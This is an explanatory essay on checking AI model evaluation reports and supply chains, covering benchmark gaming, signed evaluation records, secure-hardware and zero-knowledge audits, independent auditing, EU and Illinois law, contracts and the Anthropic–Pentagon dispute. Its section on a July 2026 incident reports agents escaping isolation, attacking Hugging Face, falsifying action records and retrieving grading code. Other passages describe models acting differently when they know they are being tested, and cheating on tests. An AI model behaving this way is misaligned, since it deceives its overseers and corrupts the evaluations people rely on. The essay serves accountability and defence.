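Forgery is the simplest case. The fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face came with a copy of OpenAI's model card, and anyone can copy an evaluation report the same way.

A report can also be accurate but describe a different version of the model from the one released. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, credited the rating to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable version was different. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the tested version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on LMArena, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain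 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta hinted at the difference by ending the leaderboard entry's name in "Experimental", but it didn't tell readers that the rating did not apply to the model they could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

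Sometimes the evaluated version of a model differs from the released one only in its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI but could not verify the final configuration of its safeguards.

A supplier could also run a test many times and report the best result. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly on any run. Its scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the best of 20 runs will average about 83.3 percent. Real models get many questions right every time or wrong every time, so their scores vary less and repeated runs raise the best score less. Picking the best of 20 versions of the model could raise it more. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. That doesn't prove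 it chose the one that scored highest, but readers of the leaderboard couldn't have known whether it did.

Settings can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, by changing two settings in its own service. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long histories. If a report leaves out such settings, the insurer may never see the reported score in use.

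Contamination means that a model was trained on a test's questions or answers, so a good score may only reflect memorization. It can happen unintentionally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A developer that later collects training data from the web could include those questions without noticing.

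Models can also affect their own results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Some models also cheat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 and found that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

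### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of models interfering with a test began when OpenAI was routinely measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran them on a benchmark called ExploitGym with some safeguards off. An agent passes a task by exploiting a flaw in a program and retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

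OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

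Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also read the records of their actions to check that they had found the flags in the intended way, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

The agents were wrong about the scoring. The public version of the benchmark checks how an agent obtained the flag, but OpenAI's internal version did not. OpenAI says the break-in therefore did not improve their scores. Without that check, an agent could also have passed by submitting a flag it had worked out, and a reader who saw only the final scores could not have told that pass from a real one.

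The agents also interfered with systems around the test. OpenAI reports that one replaced a stored copy of a related benchmark's software with its own version, though the company found no evidence that any test ran it. According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

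METR's counts are estimates. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What the report has to bind together

The evaluator can make a report checkable by putting the following items into one record and signing it. The in-toto format, which model signatures already use, could hold this record.

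| Item in the signed record | What it helps a reader detect |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model's manifest, covering weights, chat template and configuration | A report on a different version |
| Hash of the test set | Questions that someone removed or changed afterwards |
| Hash of the test software, including the scoring program | A more lenient scoring program |
| Settings, including safeguards, tools and number of attempts | A score obtained under conditions the deployer won't use |
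| Hash of the raw outputs from every run | Scores that don't match the model's answers |
| Date and the evaluator's signature | A forged report, or an old one that someone presents as new |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. A report on an agent has to record more settings, including which tools the agent could use, how long it could work and whether it could reach the internet.

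Anyone with the raw outputs can rerun the scoring program and check the 92 percent score without the model. The hash alone isn't enough for this, so the evaluator has to publish the outputs or show them to the deployer in confidence. Because of the July incident, the outputs and settings must also be stored where neither the tested agent nor the developer's staff can change them. Hashing the settings before and after the test would reveal a lasting change, but not one that an agent made and then reversed.

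To expose discarded runs, the evaluator can record each run in a transparency log before it starts. Readers can then see which runs have no published result. But a developer can still try the same public questions on its own machines as often as it likes before the official run, and those attempts won't appear in the log.

The signed record also can't reveal contamination or a model that recognised the test. And it depends on the evaluator's honesty.

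### When the deployer's file has a different hash

Suppose the evaluator tested the fine-tuner's 16-bit model, but the insurer has a 4-bit copy whose manifest has a different hash. The mismatch proves that the evaluator did not test the insurer's exact files. It doesn't prove tampering, because honest quantization also changes the hash, and it doesn't show how well the copy performs.

The quantizer's lineage record may list 9c41 as the parent and e07b as the output. If a rebuilder has also repeated the quantization and produced the same file, the insurer knows the report describes the direct parent of its model. The parent's result of 92 percent is a reasonable first guess for the quantized copy.

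To replace the guess with a measurement, the insurer can rerun part of the test. It picks 300 of the 1,000 questions at random and puts them to its copy with the recorded settings. Say the original model answered 276 of them correctly and the copy answers 264. With the raw outputs, the insurer can compare the two models question by question:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 260 | 16 |
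| **Original wrong** | 4 | 20 |

Only the 20 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which model is better. If quantization had made no difference, each model would be equally likely to be the one that got any of these questions right, and the original would be right on 16 or more of the 20 only about 0.6 percent of the time. The quantized copy is therefore very probably worse. The best estimate of the drop in accuracy is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7.

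A rerun of this size reveals less about rare failures. If both models refuse all 200 harmful requests in a safety test, the copy's true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The copy may also contain a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test.

### Committing to a secret test set

Keeping the questions secret guards against contamination, but it means that outsiders can't see whether the evaluator dropped the questions that a favoured model got wrong. A commitment removes that difficulty. The evaluator joins the complete test set *T* to a long random number *r* and publishes

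*c* = *H*(*r*, *T*)

where *H* is a hash function. The evaluator can't later find a different test set that gives the same *c*. The random number keeps the questions hidden. Without it, a developer that suspected which questions were in the set could hash its guess and see whether the result matched.

The order of events matters:

1. The evaluator enters *c* in a transparency log.
2. The developer publishes the hash of the model it is submitting.
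3. The evaluator runs the test and signs a report that includes both values.
4. When the evaluator retires the test, it publishes *r* and *T*, and anyone can recompute *c*.

With the second step, the developer can't quietly submit a model that it has trained on the questions after seeing them. The evaluator could still cheat by committing to five test sets and later opening only the one with the result it likes. Requiring the evaluator to open every commitment by a stated date would expose that.

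An evaluator that wants to keep using a test can reveal a few questions at a time. It pairs each of 1,000 questions with its own random number, hashes each pair separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. After each round it can publish 50 questions, each with a proof of about ten hashes, and replace those questions with new ones. The evaluator shouldn't choose the 50 itself, for the same reason that L-3's supplier shouldn't have chosen which chips went to the laboratory. It can use a public random number drawn after the test to select them.

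None of this shows that the questions are good or that the evaluator hasn't leaked them. Even an ordinary evaluation can leak them if the developer hosts the model, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where they may end up in the training data for the next version.

### Running the evaluation in secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes moving the whole test into a trusted execution environment, so that the developer doesn't have to show its weights to the evaluator and the evaluator doesn't have to show its questions to the developer. In outline, it works like this:

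1. Both sides inspect the test program and agree on its hash.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement of what it has loaded.
3. The developer checks the statement and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this program can read them. The evaluator does the same with the questions.
4. The program runs the test and hashes the weights, the questions and the outputs.
5. The chip signs those hashes together with the score.

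The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose smallest version is about the size of the insurer's model. The slowdown measured on NVIDIA's H100, a modern GPU, was less than about 7 percent. If that also holds for an evaluation, a ten-hour test would take at most about 42 minutes longer.

*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on trusted hardware providers. As with a hosted service, it also matters who owns the machine, so an audit run at a neutral site would give stronger evidence than one run in the developer's own data centre.

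Tests of agents are harder to protect. The chip measures the program when it loads, so the measurement stays the same even if the agent changes the settings an hour later. The evaluator would have to keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach, perhaps in a second protected environment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a score came from a particular model without relying on trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that stay short and quick to check however long the calculation was. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights and runs the model on public test inputs. The developer then proves that the committed weights produced each output and packages the proofs with the score. A customer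 can verify the score without seeing the weights. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sample of real models and found that the computation needed varied with the model.

For large language models, these proofs are still slow. At zkLLM's 803 seconds per pass, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with one pass each, would take more than nine days. Sampling can shorten this if the developer first commits to all 1,000 answers and the customer then picks 59 at random for proof, which takes about 13 hours. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the answers, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one falsified answer.

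Smaller models are closer to being practical, if Liang and colleagues are right in their estimate that models with just over a billion weights would take under a minute.

The proof covers the model's arithmetic but not the quality of the test. Because the questions are public, a developer can train on them and then truthfully prove an excellent score. Proof systems also usually calculate with whole numbers, so the developer may have to round the weights first. The proven score then belongs to the rounded model, and the insurer again has to compare two versions.

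### Who audits the developers

Most of what a large developer claims about safety doesn't fit into a single test score. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check the companies themselves, including their security and how they make safety decisions. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers took part voluntarily and could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

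Access has since improved for a few organisations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside the company.

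Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with the terms of three other assessments at OpenAI.

| Assessment | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
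| METR, July incident | Six days on site, with over a thousand unredacted records | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Six staff for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo may explain its conditions and limits publicly |
| Transluce, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

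Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

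#### Who pays

METR took no payment for its July investigation, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, though both accept computing resources. METR used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Refusing fees removes one of the conflicts of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, but the developer still chooses its assessors and decides what they may see, so an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR is unusually open about this. It writes that it did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

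Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. They also call for standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a separate body to supervise auditors, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

#### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The proposal grades them by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

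- **AAL-1** is about the best that current practice achieves. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. The auditor also assesses risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
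- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

On this scale, a company could still deceive its auditor even in a good audit today. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would probably get more work if developers adopted the plan. But the low grade they give current practice doesn't make their own organisations look good either.

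Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. For the insurer, fine-tuning and quantization are such changes. An AAL-2 audit of the original developer would not cover what the two later suppliers did.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have secrets to protect. A model's raw reasoning can reveal how its developer trained it, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the July records. Internal messages would expose far more, including matters unrelated to safety.

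Outside tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute. Each additional organisation that runs such tests adds another place where a test can go wrong. But the worst known case happened on OpenAI's own machines, so these incidents are a stronger reason to make test environments safer than to exclude outside evaluators.

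OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The limits are reasonable for a first pilot, but they can affect the findings. After the July incident, METR called for investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. An assessor who may speak only to approved employees could miss someone like Bradken's new laboratory manager.

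A developer can publish the hash of a model, a test set or a file of outputs without revealing its contents, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave out the signed record described above.

### Watching a test and repeating it

An embedded assessment resembles a witnessed test in a supplier audit. Assessors who stay for months and read the records of earlier runs see much more than an inspector who visits for a day. However, OpenAI still selects many of the records and controls whom the assessors can talk to.

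A buyer's retest needs less cooperation and is much easier with models than with steel, because testing a model doesn't use it up. The insurer can run its own 4-bit file through the same questions as often as it likes, using only some computing time. Repeating a fifth of the claims test, the share that the engineers in Gujarat repeated, would mean 200 questions.

The insurer can also write new questions from settled claims that have never left its own systems. If it runs the model on its own machines, no supplier sees those questions, and the insurer can reuse them on the next version.

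## Contracts, law and incident reporting for model suppliers

Suppose the insurer tests its model on its own settled claims and finds that the model performs much worse than the evaluation report stated. The insurer's right to compensation depends mainly on the contract, because the new AI laws give business buyers few rights against their suppliers.

Under US sales law, a description of goods that forms part of the bargain creates a warranty, even if the seller never uses that word. Courts have often applied the same rule to software. A supplier that sells a model as scoring 92 percent on a test may therefore have warranted that score. But software contracts commonly exclude promises made outside the signed document, such as those in a model card on a website. A buyer can avoid this problem by attaching the evaluation report to the contract, along with the hash of the model it describes.

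Defence buyers have stronger tools. The government pursued Bradken under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The defence rules on electronic parts also specify who pays to replace a counterfeit and who must report it. No equivalent rule covers a bad model. However, Congress's defence act for 2026 directs the defence department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering.

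### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets different duties for those who develop a model, modify it or build on it. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

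Article 53 requires the developer to prepare two sets of documents. The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes evaluation results. The developer must give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities if they ask. The second is for firms that build the model into their own products, and covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and the type and origin of its training data. The insurer could ask for the second set if it builds its own claims tool, but only the first includes the evaluation results. Neither set has to include a hash or a signature.

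Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training data.

#### Firms that modify a model

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. If the insurer's eight-billion-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

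6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of insurance claims takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or 1/50,000 of the threshold, and quantization involves no training. The fine-tuner and the quantizer therefore do not have to give the insurer any documents under Article 53, even though either could have ruined the model.

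Article 25 applies further down the supply chain, but only for high-risk uses. Setting prices for life or health insurance is high-risk, while summarising claims probably isn't. Anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties, including having a written agreement with each component supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That would give the insurer a legal basis for demanding records from its fine-tuner. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing.

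#### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with Article 53. Its standard form has one entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, "where available", and another for the earlier models the developer started from. The insurer should ask for both entries. But the Code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign.

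### The Illinois law

Illinois adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Act makes the duty to protect model weights against tampering part of a published safety framework, which developers don't need until 1 January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives the 2028 date, but Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, gives 1 January 2027 for the duty.

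The duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 140 times the estimate for the insurer's model. It covers only unreleased weights, so it offers no protection once a model is on a hosting site or a customer's server.

From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report with redactions. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

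The Illinois act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. An inflated score on insurance questions would not normally count as a statement about catastrophic risk. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Shumaker nevertheless expects the act to change vendor contracts and buyers' checks. That seems plausible, because buyers everywhere will be able to read the published reports.

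### Official rules on bills of materials

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software products to keep a bill of materials from 11 December 2027. They must show it to authorities on request but can decide whether to share it with customers. The act was written for software in general, and the list needs to cover only the product's top-level components, so it could name a model without identifying the base model it was built from or the data it was trained on.

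In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement for software security attestations. Each agency now decides whether to require a bill of materials in its contracts. Private buyers can also require one in theirs.

| Rule | Applies from | What a deployer can get | What goes only to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | August 2025 | A description of the model, if the deployer builds on it | Evaluation results and details of training |
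| EU AI Act, Article 25 | August 2026 in the original text | Information and access under a written agreement, for high-risk uses | Nothing under this article |
| Illinois act | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | Published framework, model reports and redacted audits | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | A bill of materials, if the maker agrees | A bill of materials on request |

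None of these rules guarantees the insurer a signed statement about the exact file it runs.

### Contract terms to ask for

The insurer can ask its suppliers for that statement in the contract. The following terms would cover most of what it needs.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Detail to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | Sign a manifest of every file, including the chat template, and a record of the parent model | Which key or account counts as the supplier's |
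| Notice of changes | Give, say, 30 days' notice before changing any file or serving setting | How long the old version stays available |
| Retained evaluation data | Keep the raw outputs, settings and test software | How long, and who may read them |
| Right to retest | Allow the insurer or its auditor to test the model at any time | Whether tests can run through ordinary accounts without warning |
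| Liability for false statements | Pay for losses if a statement about the model is untrue | The cap, and whether the supplier must have known |

The insurer could borrow its retention period from the Illinois act, which requires developers to keep an unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The right to retest matters most with a hosted model, because a host warned of a test can run the genuine model just for that test.

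Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees, which can be far less than the loss a bad model causes. Suppose an insurer pays a supplier €60,000 a year, and a bad model forces it to recheck 20,000 claims at €15 each. The rechecks cost €300,000, so under such a cap the insurer bears €240,000. It should ask for a higher cap for false statements about a model's origin or test results.

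Suppliers will often want to promise only that their claims are true "to the best of their knowledge". This is reasonable when a company that quantizes a model repeats the original developer's claims about training data, which it cannot check, but much less so when it describes its own work. The contract can treat these two kinds of claim separately and require the company to get matching promises from its own suppliers, as defence contractors do.

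### What open-weight licences disclaim

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model, it usually has no negotiated contract. Under Apache 2.0, a common licence for such models, the developer supplies the work "as is", without warranty of title or fitness for a purpose. The licence also excludes liability for damages unless the law requires it, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The MIT licence and Meta's Llama licences contain similar disclaimers. A developer that publishes a careless evaluation report with such a model may therefore owe the insurer nothing.

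Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as changed. Llama licences since version 3 require the name of a derived model to begin with "Llama". These terms leave a basic trace of a model's history, but the licensor normally has to enforce them, and the notices need not describe what changed.

The insurer could instead pay a company to supply the same open model under a contract. Apache 2.0 allows a redistributor to offer its own warranty for a fee. The insurer would be paying for someone to check the model and take responsibility for it, since the weights are free.

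### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A supplier can also keep some power over a model after delivering it. In 2026 two US courts considered whether this made Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a risk to the military's supply chain.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

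Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasoning in a four-page memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examines the memo in detail in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an active operation. Anthropic had told the department before the designation that it did not object to that use.

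The California court found, on evidence from Anthropic that went unrebutted, that once the company hands over a model it can't alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. On 27 August the court set aside the first designation. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that the company did not fall under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system.

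On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law with a broader definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

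The majority also observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The California court had looked at one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

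Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" here means deliberate subversion and deception, and that the law doesn't cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings apply different laws, so they don't directly conflict. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November.

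Outside reactions were also divided. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. CCIA (2026), in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, objects that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Neither is neutral, since Thayer filed a brief supporting the government and CCIA, a technology trade association, joined one supporting Anthropic.

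#### Present copy and next version

Each court is partly right about Anthropic's power over Claude. The company can't change the copy that the department holds, but it decides how the next version will behave. The department can test that version before using it, though the tests could miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances, just as they can miss a backdoor. Government lawyers made a related argument when they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Their argument applies equally to any company that replaces Anthropic, so it supports testing every supplier more than it supports excluding one.

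The insurer is more exposed than the department was, because its host can change the model overnight. It needs a contractual right to stay on the version it has approved, perhaps for a year, while it tests the next one. It should also ask for a list of the tasks that the supplier has trained the model to refuse, so that it can plan for those restrictions rather than discover them in use.

### Who collects reports of bad models

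If the insurer finds a backdoor in its model, other companies probably have the same file. If it had found a counterfeit electronic part instead, it could have warned other buyers through ERAI, which accepts reports free of charge from any organisation in the supply chain, or through the US government's GIDEP database. The law behind the defence rules also protects contractors from civil suits over their reports if they made a reasonable effort to establish that the part was counterfeit. A company that publicly accuses a model supplier has no such specific protection.

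Official channels for reporting AI incidents mostly cover severe harm. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the public can report them too. But tampering with weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a backdoor that leaked every policyholder's medical records normally wouldn't count. The reports are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2029. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, but this doesn't warn other customers any sooner.

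The OECD runs a public incident monitor, but its entries describe events and don't identify files. For example, the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and a deployer couldn't use it to check a downloaded model. MITRE, a US research organisation, runs an exchange in which companies share anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems. The reports help defenders learn about new attack techniques, but a deployer also needs the name of the affected model.

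The closest match to ERAI is probably Protect AI's public database of unsafe models, where a deployer can look up a model before using it. But its entries come mainly from the firm's own scans, and it isn't designed to collect customers' complaints about copied evaluation reports, misstated base models or hosts that swap models.

An exchange that collected such reports could list bad models by hash, and deployers could automatically check their models against the list. An attacker could evade a hash list by changing one unimportant byte and uploading the file again, so each entry would also need to include the account that published the model, the key that signed it and its stated parent model. Unlike a hash, those details can implicate an innocent supplier whose account or name someone has misused. The exchange would therefore have to let suppliers respond without delaying the warning for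 long.
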